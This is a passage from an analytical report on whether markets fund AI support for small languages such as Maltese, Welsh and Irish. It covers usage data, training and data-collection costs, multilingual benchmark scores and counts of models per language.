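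"Nearly free" has to mean cheap compared with the revenue at stake. In the language with 400,000 speakers and 20,000 paying customers, if one in ten customers would switch companies for a better version of their language, a company that improves its version would gain or keep at most €48,000 a year. The cost would therefore have to fall from €2 million to about €50,000. Basic support might become that cheap well before regular testing by native speakers does.

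Customers must also be willing to switch. Someone who chooses an assistant for its reasoning or coding will not leave it because a rival writes better Maltese. In Caminal's terms, content matters more to these customers than language, so a second language version wins few customers from rivals. In his model, a language version either exists or doesn't, but an AI version may exist and be so poor that bilingual people keep using English.

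### Do people use English because they prefer it?

Usage data should help show how many people would use AI only if it supported their language better. If weak language support keeps people from using AI, countries where most people speak a low-resource language should have fewer users than similar countries elsewhere. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares 147 economies using Microsoft's usage records. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in the low-resource group, compared with 21.3% in the rest. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the paper estimates that language accounted for only 2.1 percentage points of the gap. This is a shortfall of about 20% of current users, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38%.

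Taken at face value, the estimate implies that about 12.1% of people in those countries would use AI if the language disadvantage disappeared. About one in six of those users (2.1 of the 12.1 percentage points) would not use it otherwise. If the same were true of paying customers, the break-even size in the example would be about 9.6 million speakers, with a confidence interval of 6 million to 43 million.

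Misra and colleagues gave each country a single dominant language, which is hard to do consistently. They put Benin in the high-resource group and Côte d'Ivoire in the low-resource one, although French is the official language of both. Weighting the groups to make them comparable also left the equivalent of only about 21 comparison countries. National averages provide little information about Welsh or Sámi speakers, who are a small part of the population of rich countries with well-supported main languages.

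Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, examined which languages 54,841 regular users typed in 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who typed mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population who know English. They also compared each language's use with the average score of 15 language models on MMLU-ProX, a translated exam. Languages scoring below about 65 were rarely used, and even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that score, use was higher and generally rose with the score.

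With such a threshold, a company would see almost no demand for a language until its model handled that language fairly well. But the evidence for a threshold is only suggestive. The better-scoring languages are mostly European, and their speakers differ from others in income and internet access. The researchers also sampled at most 250 users per country, which favours languages spoken in many countries, such as Spanish, over those spoken mainly in one, such as Japanese. This limit does not explain the result for Arabic, which is the main language of some twenty countries.

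Newer data fit the view that better models bring out existing demand. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand, 34% in Japan and more than 30% in Laos and Mongolia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with 18% worldwide. Microsoft names better support for local languages as one of the main causes, and says Korean use surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. But GPT-5 was better at other things too, and Microsoft also credits image and voice features and national policies. Microsoft sells AI, and all three of these sources draw on its staff and usage records. Korean and Japanese also have tens of millions of speakers, so their growth is weak evidence about Maltese.

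Bilingual people keep using English even when chatbots work well in their other language. In *ShareChat*, a 2025 collection of 142,808 chatbot conversations, 61.8% were in English and 18.0% in Japanese. Every other language, including well-supported ones like Spanish, had less than 3%. People who share their conversations are not typical users, but surveys also find that people use more than one language. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, found that 95% of chatbot users wrote in Italian and 52% also wrote in English, partly because they thought English was more reliable. Only 26 respondents said they used Italian almost exclusively because they did not know another language, and people like them are the most likely to be additional customers.

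The language people use with a chatbot may also depend on the subject and on the language the chatbot uses first. When the students in Curaçao and Aruba chatted about local food instead of university, the share of messages in Papiamentu or Spanish rose from 15% to 24%, though Bush and colleagues could not rule out chance. The chatbot had opened both conversations in English. One student replied "Speak Papiamentu!" in English after the chatbot answered their Papiamentu in Spanish.

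Companies can underestimate demand for a language even where people use it every day. Accent Obert estimates that only one in five computers, phones and tablets in the Catalan-speaking parts of Spain has Catalan set as its preferred language. Its president, Genís Roca, says that technology companies take this as a sign of low demand, although people speak Catalan much more than their settings suggest. A company that relies on such signals may delay improving its support for a language. Speakers may then keep choosing English or Spanish, which will seem to confirm that demand is low.

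### Benefits to other speakers

Using a language makes it more useful to the other people who know it. A Maltese speaker, for example, has more reason to write in Maltese when others read and answer in it. Economists call this a network externality, a term Jeffrey Church and Ian King used in the title of their 1993 article on bilingualism. No one pays speakers for this benefit to others, so they may use the language less than would be best for them as a group.

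Bilingual Catalan speakers often choose their language based on which one the other person uses. Ara's *Only 13% of Catalan speakers maintain Catalan* (2025) reports that when they start a conversation in Catalan and the other person replies in Spanish, seven in ten switch to Spanish.

A chatbot can reply in Catalan whatever other people do, so one person's use of Catalan with it benefits other speakers less directly. They benefit when someone uses AI to write a notice, a letter or a lesson in Catalan that they will read. The text may also help train later models, and companies can see from the usage that the language has customers. A person who picks English for a slightly better answer has little reason to consider these benefits, and a company cannot charge other speakers for them.

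English has network benefits too, and they reach far more people, so network benefits alone do not show that a small language deserves support. The case is stronger for bilingual people, because those who use Maltese with an AI model can still communicate with everyone who knows English, while other Maltese speakers keep someone to read and write with. The benefit to those other speakers has no market price, which makes it difficult to say how large a subsidy it could justify.

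Caminal's models take people's language preferences as given, but he points out that the supply of media also shapes those preferences over time. Accent Obert warns that AI could have a similar effect, especially in schools and at work, where people choose whichever language gives the most reliable results. If children do their schoolwork in English because the models are better at it, they may grow up preferring English. Companies that had waited for demand in the small language would then find even less.

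## What does it cost to add a language to a model and keep it there?

In the earlier example of a language with 400,000 speakers, a company could justify spending about €50,000 a year on the customers who would switch for better quality in that language. That money has to cover text and recordings, computing time to train on them, native speakers to judge answers in post-training, tests of every new version, and staff to handle complaints, abuse and legal questions. For a small language, people who know the language are the expensive part, and computing can be one of the cheaper items. Computing gets the most attention because training a leading model costs so much in total.

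### How languages help and hinder each other

The best evidence on how much computing is needed comes from *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025). *ATLAS* reports 774 training experiments on models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters, using web text in more than 400 languages, with tests in 48 of them. The experiments measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

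Training a model on more languages leaves fewer of its limited parameters for each one, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality, but training on one language can also improve the model's performance in others.

To see which effect is larger for a given pair of languages, Longpre and colleagues took the loss that a model reached after training on 42 billion tokens of one language alone. They then worked out how many tokens in total a second model needed to reach the same loss when half its text was in the other language. If the other language made no difference, the second model would need 84 billion tokens. It would need fewer if the other language helped and more if it hindered.

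Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Sharing a script mattered more than sharing a language family, probably because languages with the same script share tokens. That may help Maltese, which is related to Arabic but written in Latin letters. But the average partner hurt performance, even when the two languages shared a script, and Urdu and Pashto did badly with every other language. English also gained less from other languages than they gained from it, so adding Catalan to a model probably does little for customers who write English.

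### What four times as many languages would cost

Longpre and colleagues put both effects into one formula for the loss in any one language:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / P^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

- L is the loss, and L∞ is the part of it that no amount of training removes.
- K is the number of languages in the training text.
- P is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens that the model reads in the language in question.
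- A, B, α and β are constants that describe how quickly loss falls as the model grows or reads more.
- φ and ψ describe how additional languages change the two fractions.

The experiments gave a φ of 0.11 and a ψ of −0.04. Because φ is positive, each added language raises the first fraction, and the model needs more parameters to bring it back down. Each added language also lowers the second fraction, since ψ is negative, so the model can reach the same loss with less text per language.

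Suppose a developer wants to expand a model from 10 languages to 40 without making it worse at any of the first 10. By this formula, the approach that needs the least computing is to make the model 1.4 times as large and train it on 2.74 times as much text in total. The text per language then falls by about 32%, because 2.74 times as much text is divided among 4 times as many languages. Computing is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the developer needs 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8, times as much. In general, multiplying the number of languages by r multiplies the computing by r^0.97.

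Because the exponent is so close to 1, sharing a model saves almost no computing per language. Going from 100 languages to 101 would take 1.01^0.97 times the computing, or about 1% more, which is nearly the average language's share. If the training run costs $100 million, the 101st language adds about $970,000. The model also has to be about 0.24% larger, which makes every answer in every language slightly more expensive for as long as the model is in use.

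### Why the real computing bill is much smaller

The formula assumes that the developer takes the same amount of text from each language, but small languages don't have enough text for that. Splitting 15 trillion tokens evenly among 101 languages would require about 149 billion from each. The 523 million words of Welsh that Penedo and colleagues collected come to about 1.3 billion tokens, if a Welsh word averages 2.5 tokens.

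Training on those 1.3 billion tokens four times would take up 0.035% of a 15-trillion-token run. If the run costs $100 million, that is about $35,000, less than a twentieth of the bill under even shares. Commercial models do rely on very uneven mixtures of languages. Meta's Llama 3 took only 8% of its training tokens from languages other than English, as Longpre and colleagues note. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, reports that well-chosen multilingual text remained "remarkably effective" when it made up less than 8% of all tokens. It also found that improving the quality of the English text raised test scores in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. A small language therefore gets some benefit from money that a developer spends on English anyway.

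The saving lowers quality. With the 1% in the formula, the model learns a 101st language as well as the first hundred, while with $35,000 it learns only what it can from 1.3 billion tokens and from related languages. Applying the formula to 101 languages is also an extrapolation, since the experiments combined at most 50 languages in equal shares and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger, and the penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew. A low loss also does not guarantee local knowledge.

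### Building on an existing model or starting again

A small community that wants its own model must either adapt a multilingual model or train a dedicated one from scratch. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches using models of 2 billion parameters. For each language tested, they compared a model trained only on that language with one trained first on a trillion tokens in 420 languages and then on that language alone. The adapted model was better at first, but the dedicated model overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

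Welsh has roughly a hundredth of the lower figure, 144 billion tokens, so a developer would have to repeat the same text about a hundred times to reach it. Even Norwegian Bokmål, with 32 billion words, would need two or three passes. Repetition stops helping long before a hundred passes, and the loss curves for Hindi and Swahili already flatten as training repeats the same text. For nearly every small language, further training of an existing model therefore makes better use of the available text than training a new one.

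The researchers say this result could change with a different starting model. A better open-weight model would give a bigger head start and push the crossover even higher. The comparison also leaves out other reasons to train from scratch, such as control over the tokenizer and over the legal status of the training text.

Adding a language to an existing model costs far less in computing than training a new one. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. Assume a processor that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Training an existing model on the Welsh text four times over then costs about $500 if it has 8 billion parameters and about $4,600 if it has 70 billion. Teams usually make many trial runs, so ten times as much is a safer guess. Training the smaller model from scratch on a trillion tokens costs about $100,000,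 and training the larger one on 15 trillion costs about $13 million. Even a "dedicated" Welsh model of either size would need over 99% of its training text to come from other languages.

### Finding text that a person wrote

The rarer a language is, the harder it is to find web text in it. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* Suppose that 10,000 of 100 billion web pages are in a rare language. A language identifier that recognises 99% of them, and mislabels one in every 10,000 other pages as that language, will return 9,900 correct pages and 10 million wrong ones. A speaker who checked each page for ten seconds would need about 14 years of full-time work. Developers instead use further automatic filters, which remove much of the rubbish but also some of the good text.

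Machine translation makes the problem worse, because a language identifier still labels a bad translation into Greenlandic as Greenlandic. The Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme example. When Kenneth Wehr took it over, he began by deleting almost everything in it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Wikipedia's language committee later agreed to close the edition. As a committee member explains in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed in twenty years. Machine translators and AI tools had filled many of the articles with nonsense.

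Greenlandic is an extreme case, but other Wikipedia editions have the same problem. Volunteers for four African languages told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's audit of the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences. This matters more for small languages than for English, because many of them get most of their web text from Wikipedia and the Bible. *SMOL* (2025), a collection of professional translations for 115 under-represented languages, warns that better translation tools may fill the web with machine-made text and so spoil later collections.

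Less is known about how much these pages harm a language model than about how common they are. The clearest measurements of the harm from bad data come from speech recognition. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI and insights on data scaling* reports on a model that got fewer than 10% of words wrong in Swahili after training on 200 hours of transcribed speech. The same type of model still got 25% wrong in Kikuyu after about 140 hours, and adding more recordings barely helped. Some Kikuyu recordings had no transcript, and transcribers had typed the same accented letters in two different ways. The languages differ as well, but CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works with volunteer linguists, considers poor data the most likely cause. A small community could spend its whole data budget and barely improve its model if the data is poor.

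### Paying for speech and text

When speakers seldom write their language, someone has to record and transcribe their speech. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, timed this work for Bambara, a language of Mali. Ten transcribers corrected machine-made transcripts of 53 hours of speech over 25 working days. Each hour of speech took 36 hours of work, counting eight-hour days. It still took about 30 hours when the researchers watched three of the transcribers in an office with reliable power. Professional transcription of English typically takes 3 to 6 hours and costs $90 to $180 per hour of speech.

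Bambara takes longer to transcribe than English because Malian schools teach in French. Even the transcribers, who all had university degrees, had mostly studied written Bambara for less than three years. The number of speakers, about 10 million, has little to do with the extra time. Welsh and Maltese children learn to write their languages at school, so transcribing those languages should take closer to the time it takes in English, though at higher wages than in Mali.

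*Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025) puts the full cost of new speech data at $100 to $150 an hour in the best case. It also estimates a cost of about $345 an hour for the Hausa part of NaijaVoices, a Nigerian collection that cost more than $600,000 in total, assuming all three of the collection's languages cost the same.

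*How Much Speech Data is Necessary for ASR in African Languages?* (Akera, Walukagga and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing speech model got fewer than 13% of words wrong after training on about 50 hours of Kinyarwanda, with further gains up to 200 hours. At the prices above, 50 hours cost between $5,000 and $17,000, and 200 hours between $20,000 and $69,000. A second type of model, described by CLEAR Global, needed 500 hours of Kinyarwanda to get its error rate below 10%, which could cost over $170,000. Collecting speech can also take years. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes a three-year project in 21 African languages that produced about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech, or some 60 hours per language.

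DeRenzi and colleagues had language models write sentences and a speech program read them aloud. Once the speech program existed, this artificial speech cost less than 1% as much as recording people. In Hausa, 250 hours of real speech plus 250 hours of artificial speech worked as well as 500 real hours. In Chichewa, which had far less real data, the artificial speech cut errors by only about 6.5%, and CLEAR Global judges the resulting system too weak for practical use. Some language models wrote Hausa when asked for sentences in Kanuri. The method saves the most money for languages that already have a fair amount of data, because it depends on models that already work well in the language.

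Buying written text at the scale pretraining needs is too expensive. If professional translation costs 15 cents a word, a million words cost $150,000, and matching the amount of Welsh on the web would cost about $78 million. Transcribing old recordings is cheaper. An hour of talk holds around 9,000 words, so at English rates a transcript costs one or two cents a word, and it captures how people actually speak. For most small languages, though, pretraining text has to come from what already exists, and paid work makes sense only for smaller sets such as example conversations and tests. Some communities first need basic tools such as keyboard layouts and digital encoding for their scripts, without which people can hardly write their language online. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization?* describes these tools as chronically underfunded.

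How much data a language needs depends on what its community wants. In 2026, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI) released a framework for a "minimum viable dataset" (*A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*). Communities use it to assess how well AI represents their language, choose a goal, and plan what to collect. Members of the working group discussed a draft with three levels: making the language searchable, then building tools such as translation and speech recognition, and finally generative AI (Vergnolle and McNulty, *MVD Progression Roadmap*, 2026). Each level had requirements for the amount of data, its cultural quality, and the community's control over its own material. A price per hour of speech leaves out the meetings, legal advice and time that consent and control require.

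Large languages and groups of languages can share some of this expense. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, have agreed to coordinate their work on language data. They aim to reach more than 3 billion people in five years. A target based on the number of people reached favours languages with many speakers, so Maltese and Sámi may benefit little.

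### Judges, tests and staff

Post-training and testing both need native speakers who can tell a good answer from a passable one, and automatic scores are a poor substitute for them. In translation tests from and into African languages, CLEAR Global found that a common automatic score was a poor guide to quality when it was low, as it tends to be for small languages. The score also could not separate accuracy from fluency. Native speakers preferred the machine's version to a human's 35% of the time for its meaning but less than 15% of the time for its natural expression, where 50% would mean equal quality. Pollard's article gives an example of why this matters. A poorly trained model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's words for "my water has broken" as saying that she had thrown away water.

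Each answer needs more than one judge, because CLEAR Global found that ratings sometimes depended more on which linguist gave them than on which model had written the sentence. Suppose three native speakers compare each of 5,000 pairs of answers, at five minutes a pair and $30 an hour. That takes 1,250 hours and costs $37,500. If three speakers also rate 500 answers from each of four new versions a year, at the same speed and pay, testing adds $15,000 a year.

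Recordings and human-written text stay useful for the next model, and so do most test questions, until they leak into the training data and make the scores unreliable. Judgements of an old model's answers lose much of their value when a new model makes different mistakes. The company pays for computing again with each new model. In between, it keeps paying to run the current one, including for the extra tokens that most small languages need.

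The company also needs someone on staff who is responsible for the language. When a user reports a threat or a scam in Maltese, a moderator must be able to read it. There may be only a few such reports a week, but the company must pay someone to be available, so the cost per report is high. Legal and policy work depends more on the country than on the language. A company with English-speaking customers in Malta already has to follow Maltese law, so adding Maltese creates little extra work of this kind. Sámi is spoken in several countries, but the large firms already operate in most of them.

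Companies could lower this cost by offering partial support, such as recognising a language without translating it. Dent and colleagues typed a sentence of Louisiana Creole, which has a few thousand speakers, into Google Translate. The program misidentified it as Bambara and produced gibberish. Users can correct a wrong guess from a menu, but the menu lists only languages that Google can translate. Recognising Louisiana Creole would cost much less than translating it, and would at least stop the program from treating it as another language. A company that recognises only the languages it can translate has to pay for both at once.

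### A rough bill for each route

Suppose a general model's maker employs one specialist for the language, at $100,000 a year including overheads. Adding $35,000 for computing, $37,500 for judgements and $15,000 for testing brings the yearly cost to about $190,000, assuming one new model generation a year. This is roughly a tenth of the €2 million in the earlier break-even example. If 5% of speakers paid €24 a year, and a dollar is treated as equal to a euro, the company would break even at about 160,000 speakers, provided none of those customers would have paid without support for the language. If that were true of only one customer in ten, it would need about 1.6 million speakers.

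So revenue from a language with 400,000 speakers could cover modest support if those speakers would not otherwise buy the product, but not if most of them would use it in English anyway. With €50,000 a year, the company could include the available web text and run a small test, but not pay a specialist. That is close to the support a language gets when a model learns it from web text and the company never lists it as supported.

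An adapted model costs very little in computing, but it needs its own engineers, while the maker of a general model already has engineers on staff. The table assumes a team of three to five people for an adapted model and at least ten for a dedicated one, at $100,000 per person. The speech figures come from the documented prices above, and the others are based on the assumptions in this section. The computing figures each cover a single run and exclude failed attempts.

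| Cost | Language added to a general model | Adapted model | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, per training run | Tens of thousands of dollars | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | $100,000 to over $10 million |
| Transcribed speech, if needed, mostly once | $5,000 to $170,000 | $5,000 to $170,000 | $5,000 to $170,000 |
| Native speakers' judgements, per generation | Tens of thousands of dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars |
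| Testing, per year | Tens of thousands of dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Staff, per year | About $100,000 | $300,000 to $500,000 | $1 million or more |

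## How well do current models handle small languages?

In 2020, Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much text and labelled data each one had. The top class held only English, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Arabic and Mandarin. Two years later, Damian Blasi and colleagues used published test results and speaker numbers to estimate how useful language technology was to people around the world, and also found it concentrated in a few languages. Data is still very unequal. In Massoud and Ahmadi's index of 8,168 languages, which builds on both studies, 73.6% score below 10 out of 100. But a lack of public data no longer always means poor performance. At least one commercial model now does as well in Maltese as in English on a demanding test, although the web collections that researchers use hold about 35 trillion words of English and less than two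 billion of Maltese.

### Fourteen games in thirty languages

Most multilingual tests are exams translated from English. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) instead tests nine models on 14 dialogue games in the 24 official languages of the EU and in Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. In one game, Taboo, a model describes a word without using certain related words, and a second copy of the model tries to guess it. In others, two copies negotiate how to split a set of items, or work out whether they have the same picture. A program enforces the rules and checks whether the players reached the goal, so nobody has to write correct answers for each language.

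A model's score in a language is the share of games it finishes without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. A model that finishes 90% of its games with an average quality of 80 therefore scores 72. Each model played about 400 games per language. The table gives scores in English and three of the smaller EU languages.

| Model | Type | English | Latvian | Maltese | Irish |
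|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Commercial | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Commercial | 84.4 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 65.6 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open-weight | 64.8 | 59.5 | 64.3 | 37.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Open-weight | 68.2 | 45.4 | 32.7 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Open-weight | 50.6 | 49.0 | 34.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 55.6 | 50.2 | 40.1 | 32.4 |
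| Mistral-Large-3 | Open-weight | 54.6 | 32.7 | 12.3 | 19.3 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | Open-weight | 21.4 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Both commercial models beat every open-weight model in all 24 EU languages. GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English. GLM-5.2, which had the best average of the open-weight models, scored almost a third lower in Maltese than in English and more than a third lower in Irish. DeepSeek-V4 scored nearly as well in Maltese as in English, but not in Irish. Of the 24 languages, every open-weight model scored lowest in either Maltese or Irish.

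Size does not explain the differences among the open-weight models. Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, did worse on average than Gemma-4, with 26 billion. A model credited with many languages can also do poorly in a small one. Massoud and Ahmadi credit an earlier version of Apertus, a Swiss model, with 1,849 languages, more than any other model in their index. The small version of Apertus that Hakimov and colleagues tested could barely play the test games in Maltese.

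Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once, so small differences in scores may be chance. GPT-5.4's lowest score, 74.1, was in Romanian, which has many times more speakers than Maltese. The model finished only 82% of its Romanian games, compared with 98% in English, but played the ones it finished almost as well as those in English. A badly translated rule could produce that pattern as easily as the model's weak grasp of Romanian could.

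Native speakers checked the games in only six languages, which did not include Maltese or Irish. GPT-5.2 translated the material and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected it. Neither played in the test, but the winning models come from the same two companies and may handle Maltese written in their predecessors' style better than other models do. The players in each game were also copies of one model, which can understand each other in stilted Maltese that would annoy a Maltese speaker. The test is therefore a better measure of whether a model can complete tasks in a language than of its fluency.

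### Do the scores follow the money?

Hakimov and colleagues also compared the scores with the economic weight of each language, which they call its linguistic economic footprint (LEF):

LEF = sum over countries of (GDP × speakers of the language ÷ population)

The sum covers every country where the language is official or co-official. For example, a country with a GDP of $500 billion where 30% of people speak the language adds $150 billion to the language's footprint.

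All seven open-weight models tended to score higher in languages with a larger footprint. The rank correlations ran from 0.22 to 0.78, though only the two highest were statistically significant. The two commercial models showed no such tendency, with correlations of −0.13 and −0.02. The amount of web text available in a language also correlated with the open-weight models' scores (0.72), but barely with those of the commercial models (0.03 and 0.06).

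The results for commercial models are the clearest evidence against the prediction that markets neglect small languages. By the earlier break-even calculations, the Maltese market is too small to fund much dedicated support. The footprint overstates even this market's value to a company, because it includes the income of bilingual people who would buy the product in English anyway. GPT-5.4 scores around 90 in most languages, so there is little variation for money to explain, but real neglect should still have caused a visible drop in Maltese, and there is none.

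The open-weight results fit the prediction better, though they don't prove that profit motivated developers. Hakimov and colleagues point out that rich economies also produce more web text. A developer who trained on the public web as it stands, without considering customers, would get much the same pattern.

It is unclear how the commercial models became good at Maltese. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that public web text alone cannot explain it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data only as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The ability could come from better data, larger models that carry over more from other languages, or both. A later section discusses whether companies deliberately pay for it.

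### Exams and longer tasks

Both commercial models in the game test have successors, but the companies' own scores for newer models are less informative about small languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averages 94.0% on Global-MMLU, the translated exam in 42 languages, up from 93.6% for Claude Fable 5. It does not report scores for each language. If 41 languages scored 94.8% and one scored 60%, the average would still be 94.0%. The missing scores matter because some earlier Claude models did far worse in Yoruba than in any large language.

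*DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asia, groups languages by how much data they have. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages on mathematics, and 86.5 and 86.1 on science. Open-weight models' scores fell steeply in the same low-resource languages. On a translation error scale where lower is better, the best commercial models scored 2.4 for well-resourced languages and the open-weight Gemma-3-27B scored 2.9. For low-resource languages, the scores were 3.5 and 6.1. A developer who tested only well-resourced languages would see little reason to pay for the commercial model.

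Low-resource languages in a Southeast Asian test can have millions of speakers. The *DeepSEA* results are good evidence that commercial models can work with little public data, but weaker evidence that they serve small populations.

Tasks with many steps, such as booking a trip or filling in a form on a website, are harder. *BabelArena* (2026) tested models as agents, which use software tools to complete tasks, and examined 1,600 failed attempts. In low-resource languages, a larger share of the failures involved misusing a tool or losing track of the order of steps. A model may therefore chat well in a language but still handle these tasks poorly in it.

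But a gap behind English does not by itself show that a market is too small. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), another test of agents, the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7 in English on one set of tasks and only about 37 in Spanish, German and French, which have very large and mostly wealthy markets. Developers seem to build and test agents mainly in English, so the agents work less well in other languages.

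Some of this may be cheap to fix. In *LoWAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six websites in five languages, including low-resource ones, and tested eight models on 3,000 tasks on those sites. Post-training on a small number of recorded attempts significantly improved performance in the low-resource languages. If a few examples are enough, cost is less of an obstacle than whether anyone at the company plans to support the language.

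### Paying more for a worse answer

Speakers of small languages also pay more to use AI models, because their text takes more tokens. Hakimov and colleagues found that a typical model uses about 1.4 tokens per word in English and 3.0 in Maltese. Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, Dutch and German take up to 1.9, while Finnish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian, Hungarian and Greek take between 2.6 and 3.1. The pattern is nearly the same for every provider, so customers can't avoid it by switching. Claude Opus 4.8 stands out only for using about 50% more tokens per word than the median model across the EU languages.

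Across all nine models, running the same set of games cost 31% more in the median non-English language than in English, and scores were 10% lower. The gap was much larger for Irish. The median model cost 2.2 times as much to run in Irish as in English and scored 58% as high, so its score per dollar was about a quarter of what it was in English.

Tokens per word explain only part of the difference in cost. Latvian and Lithuanian need about the same number, but the games cost $32 to run with GPT-5.4 in Latvian and $54 in Lithuanian. Players may have taken longer in Lithuanian because of a weakness in the model or a fault in the translated games. The same could be true of Irish, where the games also cost $54, so the token counts are a more reliable guide than the 2.2 figure to what an ordinary Irish conversation costs.

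Agents add to the cost because they process long instructions as well as the user's words. In *BabelArena*, the fixed part of the input took 1.14 to 1.31 times as many tokens in well-resourced languages as in English, and 1.89 to 2.51 times as many in low-resource languages.

The lack of cheap models that work well in some small languages may matter more than the price of tokens. In English, Gemma-4 scored 50.6 and cost 52 cents for the whole set of games. In Irish, no open-weight model scored above 40.5. An Irish speaker who wanted a score of at least 50 would have to pay about a hundred times as much for GPT-5.4, or more still for Claude Opus 4.8, though both are much better models than Gemma-4. In Maltese, DeepSeek-V4 reaches that score for $5. A school or town hall that needs thousands of routine answers is likely to notice this difference more than someone with a monthly subscription.

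Speakers of a small language can get a good product if they buy the most expensive one, but their choice narrows quickly at lower prices. The simple prediction is therefore wrong about the strongest models, though a weaker version of it holds.

### Counting models

The games cover 30 languages, each an official language of at least one state. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,003 languages by counting models instead of testing them. It uses archived copies of Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models and datasets, from each December between 2020 and 2025.

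When languages are ranked by number of models, the number falls at two different rates. Down to about rank 116 (Maithili, a language of India and Nepal), it is inversely proportional to rank to the power of 0.89. By that rule, the 100th language has a little over half as many models as the 50th. Further down, the exponent is 1.69, and doubling the rank cuts the number by more than two thirds. Most languages above rank 116 are official languages of states or international bodies, and are used by schools, administrations and publishers.

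The number of speakers explains much less, only about 30% of the variation in the number of models among languages with at least one (R² = 0.30, with both on a logarithmic scale). On average, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

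Several Sámi languages also have far more models than their size would predict, including Inari Sámi, which has only a few hundred speakers. Occhini and colleagues credit the EU's institutional support for minority languages. This explanation is plausible and agrees with what Massoud and Ahmadi say about Basque and Welsh, but Occhini and colleagues did not test it. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English also have unusually many models, although they have no communities of speakers for governments to protect or companies to sell to. Academic interest and free, well-edited texts can evidently lead people to build models too.

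These counts don't measure how good the models are. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that a model on Hugging Face is evidence that somebody worked on a language, but the model may not work at all. Some developers tag one model with hundreds of languages, so the researchers repeated the count with single-language models and found even more concentration. Undercounting is at least as serious a problem here. Hugging Face hosts models that people can download, so the count leaves out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two that did best in Maltese and Irish.

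The growing gap between languages in the number of models may not mean a growing gap in how well models serve their speakers. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages with very few models gained about four. But English speakers have little use for another 50,000 models, and one good general model could greatly help speakers of a language that has none.

Massoud and Ahmadi compared the social conditions of languages with how well models did on tests in them. On a reading test in 112 languages, model performance was only weakly related to the number of speakers, with a rank correlation of 0.27. It was more closely related to how secure a language is, on a scale from international use to extinction, with a correlation of 0.55. For translation across 807 languages, the number of speakers had the stronger correlation, at 0.41 compared with 0.34 for security. Institutions therefore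 seem to matter, but whether they matter more than the number of speakers depends on the task.

These findings complicate the market prediction. If commerce alone decided which languages got technology, Nigerian Pidgin should have far more than Breton, unless its speakers' lower incomes entirely outweighed their greater numbers. Models for Pidgin are scarce, but not because it has too few speakers.

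### Languages with no state behind them

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025), which uses web data collected in 2023, reports that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that supply training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence. Unlike Icelandic, Javanese is not a national language; its speakers live in Indonesia, where the national language is Indonesian.

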